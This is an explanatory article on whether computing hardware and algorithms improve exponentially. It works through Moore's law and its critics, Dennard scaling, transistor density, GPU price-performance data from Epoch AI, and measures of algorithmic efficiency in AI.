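# Do computing hardware and software both improve exponentially, and what evidence would prove it?

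## What does it mean to say that computing improves exponentially?

The price of a computation depends on how much each operation costs and how many operations are needed. Better hardware, meaning chips and the other physical parts of a computer, lowers the cost per operation. Better algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow, reduce the number of operations. Many people who write about technology describe both kinds of progress as exponential. For example, Crosbie's *Elon Musk Explains How A.I. is Advancing "Like a Tidal Wave"* quotes the entrepreneur, speaking at a conference about the International Space Station, as seeing "a double exponential at work" in artificial intelligence (AI), with hardware capabilities and the software talent going into the field both increasing exponentially. Whether such a claim is true depends on what "exponential" means and what one measures.

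### Growth by a constant percentage

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal period. If it starts at x₀ and has the growth rate g, its value after time t is

x(t) = x₀·e^(gt)

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. To find the doubling time T, set x(T) equal to 2x₀. The starting value cancels, which leaves e^(gT) = 2, and so T = ln 2 / g. Because x₀ has dropped out, the quantity takes as long to go from one to two as from a million to two million.

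The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The continuous growth rate g satisfies e^g = 1.49, so g = ln 1.49, or about 0.40. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by g gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. The common shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works well for small rates but badly here, where it gives 1.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists the 49% rate in three equivalent notations: 1.49× a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

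Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g. Analysts therefore plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On that scale, exponential growth is a straight line, growth with a falling percentage rate flattens, and superexponential growth, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, bends upward.

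However, a line can be fitted to points that do not lie on it. Epoch AI got its 49% annual rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of twelve quarterly values, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation of chips. The first and last quarters alone would give a rate of about 40%. So 49% is a fair average for the three years, but the rate was far from constant.

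### Exponential growth can be slow

An economy that grows by 2% a year grows exponentially. It doubles every 35 years and becomes a hundred times as large in about 233 years. If a programmer makes a program a hundred times faster in one afternoon by replacing a clumsy method, that single gain is not exponential growth. On a logarithmic chart, it is one step between two flat stretches. A series of steps can still approximate an exponential if each step multiplies performance by a similar factor and the steps come at regular intervals. This matters for computing because chips arrive in generations.

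In everyday usage, "exponential" can loosely describe any extremely rapid increase. Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* defends this sense on the ground that lexicographers record how people use words, and it collects complaints from mathematicians who dislike it. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) explains the word as "number keeps going up faster", although it also mentions steadily repeated doublings. Laboratorium's *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006) gives the strict definition, in which each value is the previous one multiplied by the same constant factor. Only this strict sense makes a claim that a series of measurements could contradict. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, for example, go up faster and faster, rising by 3, then 5, then 7, but they are not exponential in the strict sense because their percentage growth falls from 300% at the first step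 to 21% between the tenth and the eleventh.

### Measures of hardware

Moore's law, the best-known statement about hardware, concerns the number of components on a chip. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* notes that Gordon Moore originally limited his claim to the number of transistors per unit area, and that others have since extended it to almost every measure of hardware performance. These measures need not improve at the same rate.

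A computer's speed matters more to its users than its number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up its chips. Engineers usually state speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where a floating-point operation (FLOP) is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Performance per watt, the speed achieved for each watt of electrical power, matters to anyone who pays for electricity or has to cool a building full of machines. Price-performance is the speed that a given amount of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as the number of calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip on which developers train most AI systems. Epoch AI's *AI chips* tracks performance, energy efficiency and price-performance as separate trends.

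The rate of improvement depends on whether one measures performance or performance per dollar. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300, which first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is equivalent to steady growth of about 80% a year in performance and about 49% a year in performance per dollar. Both rates are correct, but the first considerably overstates how quickly computing is getting cheaper. Both are calculated from the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real programs seldom reach.

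Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over decades. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) gives a doubling time of about two years for transistor counts and 1.5 years for the computational capacity of computers between 1975 and 2009. Over thirty years, a quantity grows by a factor of about 33,000 if it doubles every two years and about a million if it doubles every 1.5 years.

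### Measures of software

In comparisons with hardware, "software" means algorithms, and progress means reaching a fixed result with fewer operations. In ordinary speech the word covers whole programs, with their menus, features and millions of lines of code, but none of these measures efficiency. A word processor can double in size and take longer to open the same letter. Musk's "software talent" does not measure efficiency either, because talent is an input to the work.

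The factor by which a new algorithm reduces computation can depend on the size of the problem. Sorting a list is the textbook example. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that many sorting methods need a number of operations proportional to n², where n is the length of the list, while quicksort needs on average a number proportional to n log n. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, quicksort reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 100 for a list of a thousand items and about 50,000 for a list of a million.

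This sort of analysis does not work for neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI, because they find approximate solutions to problems whose difficulty nobody can state as a number n. Researchers have usually reported higher test scores instead, but these are a poor measure of growth. An accuracy score cannot pass 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, and gains of the same size can be very different achievements. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first improvement cuts errors by a factor of about 500, while the second cuts them by almost half.

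*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* held the result fixed and counted the operations needed to reach it. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. The paper's version of AlexNet put the right label among its first five guesses 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each later network, the paper calculated the compute, or total amount of calculation, needed to match that score by multiplying the operations per training image by the number of images in a pass through the data and the number of passes. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

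Even this definition leaves choices open. ansonwhho's blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the estimated halving time for required compute can change by a factor of ten depending on which score is held fixed. It also separates two questions that are often confused: how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one's result, and how much less the new method needs to match the old one's. The answers can differ because, as in the sorting example, the better method's advantage may be much larger on the harder, newer task.

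Researchers often restate a saving in operations as a gain in "effective compute". *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed result every year, effective compute doubles every year, even on unchanged machines. In AI, the improvement can also come from better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes in its definition of software progress. For that reason, it calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", probably a bit of a misnomer.

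### Two exponentials multiplied together

Cheaper operations and fewer operations multiply each other's effect. Suppose hardware price-performance grows as x₀·e^(gt) and algorithmic efficiency as y₀·e^(ht). Their product is

x₀·e^(gt) · y₀·e^(ht) = x₀y₀·e^((g+h)t)

which is again an exponential, with the constant rate g + h. The table takes hardware at 1.5 times a year, close to Epoch AI's recent figure, and software at 3 times a year, an estimate for AI that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites next to a slower hardware rate of 1.3.

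| Year | Hardware | Software | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 9 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 27 | 91.1 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 81 | 410 |

Each number in the last column is 4.5 times the one above it, and that ratio would be the same in year twenty. The combined quantity doubles every 5.5 months, compared with 20.5 months for the hardware and 7.6 for the software. It grows faster than either, but its growth rate is constant, so combining the two exponentials does not make the growth superexponential.

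A true double exponential has an exponential in its exponent, and it takes an extra assumption to get one. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the argument in equations. Let V be computing power per unit cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is an ordinary exponential. Feedback between computers and knowledge is not yet enough. He then adds the resources that society spends on computing, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and lets them multiply the speed of learning:

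dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The resources multiply the growth rate of knowledge, whereas in the table, software multiplies only the level hardware has reached.

On a generous reading, Musk's remark could fit this second model, with software talent as N. But the model holds only if doubling resources doubles the pace of learning, and the history of chips is evidence against that. Hernandez and Brown quote a finding by Bloom and colleagues that keeping chip density doubling at its regular pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The additional researchers sustained the rate of improvement but didn't raise it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a newer, related argument, in which AI systems improve AI software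 and progress speeds up if the feedback outweighs the diminishing returns to research.

Multiplying hardware and software gains also requires counting each gain only once, but the border between the two is blurry. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post on large language models (LLMs), imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and problems with the connections between them reduce the share to 40% until clever programming restores it to 60%. The programmers could claim a gain of 1.5 times, but multiplying that by the full growth in chips would count it twice, because the larger set of chips runs at the same 60% as before.

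The post also breaks down one case. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance with a model called nanochat for $73, roughly 600 times less. The post suggests that this 600 is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the machine and 8 from better data. This split is a plausible guess that its author did not check in detail. If it is right, software in the broad sense accounts for a factor of 100, and learning algorithms alone for 5.

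Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, they looked only at openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The post on LLM progress quotes their resulting estimate, a factor of about 3 a year.

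Spending more money also increases total computing, without improving hardware or software. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, the product of 300,000 times more compute and algorithms 25 times as efficient. Much of the 300,000-fold increase came from developers buying more chips and running them in parallel. Total computing can therefore grow exponentially even if the price-performance of each chip doesn't improve.

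### Explaining, describing and forecasting

Someone who calls growth exponential may be explaining it, summarizing data or making a prediction. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modeling, which tests a causal theory, descriptive modeling, which summarizes data compactly, and predictive modeling, which predicts observations not yet made. Kurzweil uses his equations to explain growth. Epoch AI's 49% figure summarizes twelve quarters of chip sales. Moore made a prediction in 1965, writing that he saw no reason for the growth rate to change for at least ten years. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others, and Shmueli shows that a wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

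## Did the number of components on a chip grow exponentially?

A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on one piece of silicon. In 1965 chips cost more than the same circuits wired together from separate parts, and the military was their main buyer. The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, who then ran the research laboratory at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years. In *Moore’s Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls that he mainly wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the cheap way to build electronics.

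### The cheapest chip

Moore began with the cost of each component. Processing and packaging a small piece of silicon costs about the same whether it carries five components or ten, so doubling the number nearly halves the cost of each. But every extra component adds a chance of a defect, and one defect can ruin the whole chip. Past a certain number of components, so many chips fail that the cost per component rises again. So at any given time, a particular number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, put the 1962 number at about ten.

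Moore wrote that the number of components on the cheapest chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected that to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He saw no technical obstacle, because existing methods could fit 65,000 components into a quarter of a square inch, and making chips with almost no defects would take only engineering effort.

Moore's two cost estimates imply growth slower than a doubling every year. Growth from 10 to 50 components in three years is a doubling every 15 or 16 months, and another ten years at that pace would give about 11,000 components on a chip. The yearly doubling came from a separate graph of products that Fairchild had made. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* lists those products, drawing on research by David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum.

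| Year | Components | Doubling every year from 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | 58 | 64 |

The fit is very close. It remains close without the first point, which was a single transistor and not an integrated circuit, because growth from 7 components to 58 in three years is still a doubling every 12 months. But five products from one company, the last of them still in the laboratory, are weak evidence for a forecast of thousandfold growth. One of the counts is also inferred. For 1963, Laws chose a chip with 18 components because that number matches the height of the point on Moore's graph, but in a photograph of the chips that a colleague of Moore's took in 1967, the chip for that year has 33.

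Moore treated real products as a guide to the cheapest chip because, as he explained in 1995, costs rose so steeply beyond the minimum that the most complex chip on sale could not be much more complex than the cheapest one.

### The revision of 1975

By 1975 Moore was at Intel, the chip maker he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had approximately doubled every year since integrated circuits first appeared. He plotted the most complex chips and no longer mentioned the cheapest. The last chip on his plot was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory chip that stores information as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. Intel's version held 16,384 bits.

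Moore split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same space, which together give a factor of about 640. Doubling every year for 16 years would give about 65,000, so a factor of about 100 remained. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

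Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Dividing the natural logarithm of each factor by 16 years gives a rate of 0.19 for area, 0.22 for finer lines and 0.29 for cleverness. The sum is 0.69, or ln 2, which corresponds to doubling every year. But a CCD already packs its working parts side by side, so Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, the rate falls to about 0.40 and the doubling time lengthens to 1.7 years. Moore rounded cleverness's share up to half of progress and predicted that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade.

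Moore had predicted a later slowdown because he knew that Intel was working on CCD memories of 64 and 256 kilobits, which would keep the yearly doubling going. Intel never sold them because alpha particles, a form of radiation given off by packaging materials, erased bits stored in the chips, and the slowdown came at once. According to Semiconductor Digest, the old trend implied that a 64-kilobit chip of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard memory type, would appear in 1976. Customers could not buy one until 1979.

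Moore's reasoning was more accurate than the growth rate he announced. The largest memory chips went from 16 kilobits in 1975 to 64 megabits, a size he expected to be on sale in 1995. That is 12 doublings in 20 years, or one every 20 months, almost exactly the 1.7 years that chip area and finer lines alone imply. Moore admitted in 1995 that he should have drawn that steeper trend line and started it immediately. He also found that the gain from finer lines had stayed on almost the same exponential for 35 years, which is good evidence that one contributor to the component count grew steadily.

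Another of Moore's extrapolations failed. He had expected wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to keep growing about as fast as the chips. A colleague pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. When Moore told the story in 2006, the industry was using wafers about 12 inches (300 millimetres) wide.

### Tuomi's case against the law

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi, a former Nokia researcher then at a European Commission research institute, wrote that the law "never was valid." Some of his evidence shows only that people quoted the wrong doubling time, but some bears on whether growth was exponential at all.

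Tuomi started with Moore's 1975 arithmetic. The calculation requires about 64,000 components, but the CCD held 16,384 bits and sits at roughly 32,000 components on Moore's graph. Nobody had measured the factor of 100. Moore got it by assuming that the count had doubled every year and dividing the result by 640. Tuomi is right that it therefore cannot be evidence of the doubling. In his 1995 talk, Moore clarified the count by crediting a CCD with two components per bit, which makes about 32,000. That reduces the leftover factor to 50 and means the forecast of 65,000 was twice too high.

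A factor-of-two error in a component count makes little difference to the growth rate over ten years. The choice of chip matters more, as the table shows. Each doubling time is calculated assuming a start at 64 components in 1965, and the processor's figure includes only transistors.

| Chip used for 1975 | Components | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The chip Moore forecast | 65,000 | 12 months |
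| CCD memory, two components per bit | 32,000 | 13 months |
| CCD memory, one component per bit | 16,384 | 15 months |
| Intel's 8080 processor | 4,500 | 20 months |

The dispute over the count is therefore about the doubling time. Resolving it would not show whether growth was exponential, because any two points on a graph yield some doubling time, whether or not the growth between them was exponential.

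Because Moore switched from plotting the cheapest chip to plotting the most complex one, his graph may show a straight line that no single type of chip followed. Intel sold the CCD memory for only a few months, so it was probably never the cheapest way to buy components. Tuomi reports that by 1979 Moore was calling his curve a limit, and that most of the Intel chips he plotted fell below it by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, argues that it looks accurate because it is really several laws, each of which replaced the last as the industry changed. Memory chips repeat one simple cell, so designers can pack them densely, and in the late 1970s they displaced processors on the graphs. A graph of each year's most complex chip can therefore switch from one type to another.

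However, the switch did not distort the 1975 figure much. Mollick judges the original forecast quite accurate, and Tuomi mentions a chip that supports him, a 16-kilobit DRAM that Intel introduced in the same year as the CCD. It had slightly more than 16,384 transistors and about as many capacitors, again roughly 32,000 components in total. It was a mainstream product that the industry sold for years.

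The dates are harder to pin down. The 16-kilobit DRAM was available in 1976, but Tuomi infers from shipments that its cheapest year may have been 1983. Nine doublings since 1965 would have taken 11 years by the first date and 18 by the second, giving a doubling time of 15 months or two years. If the delay between a chip's launch and its cheapest year were constant, using either kind of date throughout would give the same doubling time, but mixing them would not. The two-year figure mixes them, because it runs from 1965, when the chip behind Moore's data point had not yet gone on sale, to the DRAM's estimated cheapest year.

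Growth also faltered between Moore's two papers. Tuomi cites Moore's later account that manufacturers put fewer components on chips between 1965 and 1968 than they could have, because they lacked designs that many customers would buy and could not fit enough connecting wires to the package. Manufacturers overcame these problems when calculators and memory chips created a mass market for a few standard designs. A graph that plots only the most complex chips of 1965 and 1975 would not show such a pause.

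### Processors from 1971 to 2000

Intel's processors provide a cleaner test because they are one type of chip from one manufacturer. Tuomi first used them to test the most popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. Moore denied proposing that figure and traced it to a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in processor speed. Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors. Doubling that number every 18 months gives about 1.5 billion in 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling it every two years gives 52 million. The 18-month estimate is therefore about 35 times too high, and the two-year estimate is about a quarter too high.

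The law fits the years in between less well. Tuomi estimated from Intel's list of its processors that the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family arrived, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Those are annual growth rates of 46%, 29% and 17%. The estimates come from trend lines through irregular data, and they leave out some of the jumps from one family to the next. Still, doubling every two years from 1971 would have produced about 18 million transistors by 1997, roughly two and a half times as many as the Pentium II had that year.

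The Pentium 4 then made up most of the gap in three years. Most of its transistors belonged to cache, a fast memory that Intel had earlier put on separate chips. Part of the increase therefore came from moving memory onto the processor, and the number of transistors that do the calculating would have risen more slowly. Growth is not strictly exponential if its percentage rate falls by more than half and then rises sharply, whatever the average rate.

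In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil calculated that Intel's processors had gone from 5,000 transistors in 1974 to 42 million in 2000, which is 13 doublings in 26 years, or one every two years. The arithmetic is correct, and Tuomi's own figures for 1971 and 2000 give nearly the same result, a doubling every 24 or 25 months, so they did not really disagree about the average. But Kurzweil used only the first and last values, which cannot show what happened in between. The average would be the same if the count had stayed flat for 25 years and then grown 8,400-fold in the last year.

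How much the deviations matter depends on the purpose. In 1997, processors were a little more than one doubling behind a trend line that had predicted 13 doublings. That error matters little for estimating roughly how many components chips will have in a few decades, but it matters a lot for planning a product four years ahead. Over the long run, processors stayed close enough to a two-year doubling for an exponential to be a useful summary, though it predicted growth poorly over any particular five years.

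### The price of transistors and computers

Kurzweil also pointed out that the price per transistor had halved about every 1.6 years, faster than the number of transistors on a chip had doubled. In his 1995 talk, Moore similarly estimated that the cost of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold since 1960, which is a halving every 18 months.

Tuomi had been discussing the price of computers, which fell more slowly. He concluded that it had not halved every 18 months, but he converted the rates incorrectly. For price falls of 20% and 30% a year, he gives halving times of 45 and 32 months, which are the doubling times for *increases* of 20% and 30%. The correct halving times are 37 and 23 months, still well above 18. The mistake changes the answer for the late 1990s. Adjusted for quality improvements, desktop computer prices fell by about 41% a year between 1994 and 1999, which is a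 halving every 16 months, not every 24 as Tuomi says. The 18-month rule therefore fails for the earlier decades but, on this estimate, holds for the late 1990s. In another estimate that he cites, prices fell by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000.

On whether growth was exponential, the same data support Tuomi. The decline in desktop prices accelerated from 18% a year between 1976 and 1989 to 34% a year in the early 1990s and then 41%. Memory chip prices fell more slowly over time, by 41% a year in the late 1970s but only about 19% a year between 1986 and 1996. Processor prices fell by an average of 35% a year from 1985 to 1996, equivalent to halving every 1.6 years, which matches Kurzweil's figure for transistors. But they fell by 12% in 1988 and 66% in 1995, so Kurzweil's figure is a reasonable average of very uneven changes.

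### Clock speed and Dennard scaling

More transistors do not automatically make a computer faster, because its speed also depends on the processor's clock, an electrical pulse that sets the pace of operations. The IBM personal computer of 1981 ran at about 5 megahertz, or five million pulses a second. By 2000, processors ran at about 2 gigahertz, 400 times as fast. Clock speeds levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz from about 2002.

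Clock speed never grew at a steady rate. In the personal computers for which Tuomi had data, it rose about fourfold in the first decade, doubling every five years, and then somewhat less than tenfold from 1986 to 1995, doubling about every three years. It then rose even faster until growth stopped soon after 2000, so a forecast made in 2000 by extending the curve would have been too high.

The increase had depended on Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. If engineers reduce every dimension of a transistor and its voltage V by a factor of k, its capacitance C, the charge it holds per volt, also falls by a factor of k. The energy needed to switch the transistor is proportional to CV², so it falls by a factor of k³. The smaller transistor can switch k times as often, so its power, the energy per switch times the number of switches per second,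 falls by a factor of k². Its area also falls by a factor of k², so the power per unit of area stays the same. With k = 1.4, a chip of a given size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat.

Dennard scaling broke down because voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, a transistor no longer shuts off properly, and current leaks through it even when it is idle. If the voltage stays fixed, making transistors 1.4 times smaller in length and width fits twice as many into the same area but cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of 1.4. Heat per unit of area then rises by 40% at the old clock speed, and doubles if the transistors run 1.4 times as fast.

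Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if parts of it can run in parallel. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates that computing power grew about 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s and has grown much more slowly since. Transistor counts kept rising through both periods.

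### Transistor density by manufacturing generation

Growth in the number of transistors that fit into a given area has slowed too, although the names of the manufacturing generations make this hard to see. Manufacturers name each generation after a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The name once had a stable relationship to the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that turns it on and off, and the named length fell from 1,500 nm in 1982 to 90 nm in 2002. The names lost their connection to any real dimension in 2012, when the industry began to build transistors as upright fins. Soft Machines describes them as a marketing device. If the names were real lengths, going from 90 nm to the "2 nm" generation of about 2025 would multiply density by about 2,000, which would mean it had kept doubling about every two years.

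A better measure is the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Soft Machines estimates it by multiplying the minimum distance between neighbouring wires by the distance from one transistor's gate to the next. The table shows the resulting trend in density and the industry's plan for 2031.

| Generation | Transistor design | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm to 90 nm, 1994 to 2002 | Flat | Doubled every 2.2 years |
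| Next three generations, to 2009 | Flat | Slightly slower growth |
| Fin generations, from 2012 | Upright fin | Earlier trend continued for about another decade |
| "2 nm", about 2025 | Gate wrapped around thin wires | Growth levelled off markedly |
| Planned for 2031 | Two transistors stacked | Roughly doubles through stacking |

The first row shows a faster rate of miniaturisation than Moore's early figures, so the rate rose before it fell. According to Moore, each new generation doubled density, and generations used to arrive about every three years. Once companies noticed this pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors.

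The data for the recent slowdown are weaker than the data for the earlier growth. For generations after 2017, the blog takes its figures from successive editions of an industry roadmap, which includes projections. But the roadmap does not forecast a lasting return to shrinking. It projects that dimensions will stop shrinking after the 2031 generation and that additional density will come from stacking layers of circuits.

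Soft Machines concludes that Moore's law in its strict sense has ended, because growth with a lengthening doubling time is no longer exponential. For density, this follows from the definition, but the number of components on a chip also depends on the chip's area. Manufacturers now mount several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base, as in Nvidia's H100 AI processor. If such a package counts as one chip, the number of components can keep rising even if density does not. Moore promised in 1965 that components would become cheaper, but components added this way need not be, because twice as much silicon costs more to make.

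## Is hardware still getting cheaper at a constant rate?

Chips' performance per dollar kept rising through 2025 despite slower growth in transistor density, although the rate varied a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), recent AI chips have gained from better designs and from arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers, as well as from denser transistors. The retail price of memory, however, rose about fivefold in the year to August 2026.

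### Graphics chips from 2006 to 2021

Epoch AI collected data on 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, before the AI boom. It divided each chip's speed, measured in operations per second on 32-bit numbers, by its price and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the results. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is about 33% a year, somewhat slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

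The result depends on which chips one includes. The last column shows how much performance per dollar would grow over 15 years at each rate.

| GPUs | Doubling time | Growth over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 models | 2.46 years | 68-fold |
| Best value in each month | 2.95 years | 34-fold |
| 26 models common in machine-learning research | 2.07 years | 152-fold |

The chips in the last row may not have improved faster than the others. Researchers used middling GPUs in the early years and some of the best ones later, so part of the gain probably came from buying better products. With only 26 GPU models, the confidence interval is also wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and includes the figure for all GPUs. Epoch AI therefore trusted the 2.5-year figure more.

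Earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. A 2019 analysis gave GPU doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in a single step. The 1.8-year figure probably rested on only nine data points. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed a 25-fold improvement every five years, which would be a doubling every 13 months. In the 470-chip dataset, even raw speed, ignoring price, took 2.3 years to double.

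### AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025

The 49% annual growth rate comes from a newer study, in which Epoch AI covered 24 types of AI chip. The older study counted every model once, however many people bought it. The newer one weights each chip by its sales. For each quarter, it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(Pᵢ·nᵢ) / Σ(cᵢ·nᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the performance of chip type i, cᵢ is its price and nᵢ is the number sold. Spending on each type is sᵢ = cᵢ·nᵢ, so the top of the fraction equals Σ(Pᵢ/cᵢ)·sᵢ. The result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending. A chip on which buyers spend ten times as much counts ten times as much.

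The new study also uses a different unit of performance, multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so a plain count of operations would rise whenever engineers switched to shorter numbers. In the new unit, a thousand 8-bit operations count the same as five hundred 16-bit operations. The older study avoided the problem by counting only 32-bit arithmetic, but that misses much of the speed of modern AI chips, which have circuits called tensor cores for multiplying tables of shorter numbers. In its hardware database, Epoch AI separates the growth in raw operations per second, about 20% a year, from the gains due to tensor cores and shorter numbers.

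Users do benefit from shorter numbers, but the gain is limited. Common AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which makes chips roughly four to eight times as fast, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats further. A forecast that extends the growth in plain operations per second assumes that this gain will continue.

Epoch AI's published table makes it possible to check the growth rate. It states each chip's performance per dollar relative to Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price, with spending in billions of 2025 dollars. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent 0.76 on the A100, which scored 0.63, 1.83 on the H100 and its variant the H200, which scored 0.80, and 1.19 on other chips, which averaged 1.28. The weighted average is

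(0.63 × 0.76 + 0.80 × 1.83 + 1.28 × 1.19) / (0.76 + 1.83 + 1.19) = 3.47 / 3.78 = 0.92

The next table repeats this calculation for later quarters and compares the results with a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all twelve.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 3.8 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 2023, third | 11.9 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
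| 2024, first | 22.4 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 2024, third | 32.4 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| 2025, first | 42.0 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| 2025, third | 50.9 | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| 2025, fourth | 60.1 | 2.32 | 2.14 |

The 2.5-fold rise from the first quarter to the last is equivalent to steady growth of 40% a year. The fitted line rises faster, at 49% a year, because the first quarter was well above the line.

The quarterly values start above the line, stay below it throughout 2024 and finish above it. If growth were constant apart from random noise, they would scatter around the line with no such pattern. The confidence interval around the 49% describes only the uncertainty about the line's slope, not whether a straight line is the right shape.

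The growth is uneven because the study gives most chips a single price for the whole period, so the average changes mainly when buyers switch from one chip to another. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and H200 accounted for 70% of spending. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79%. With most of that switch complete, performance per dollar rose by only 2.5% in the last quarter.

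Trade policy affected the average too. Nvidia sold a less powerful chip, the H20, in China, where American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips. The H20 delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, and it accounted for a tenth of all spending in the second quarter of 2024. Between the first quarter of 2023 and that quarter, the average grew by about 5% a year with the H20 included and 12% without it.

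The steps from one chip generation to the next were also irregular. Among Nvidia's main chips, the H100 offered 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023. The GB200 offered 91% more than the H100 when it arrived in late 2024, and half a year later the GB300 offered 32% more than the GB200. Three steps are too few to establish a long-run rate.

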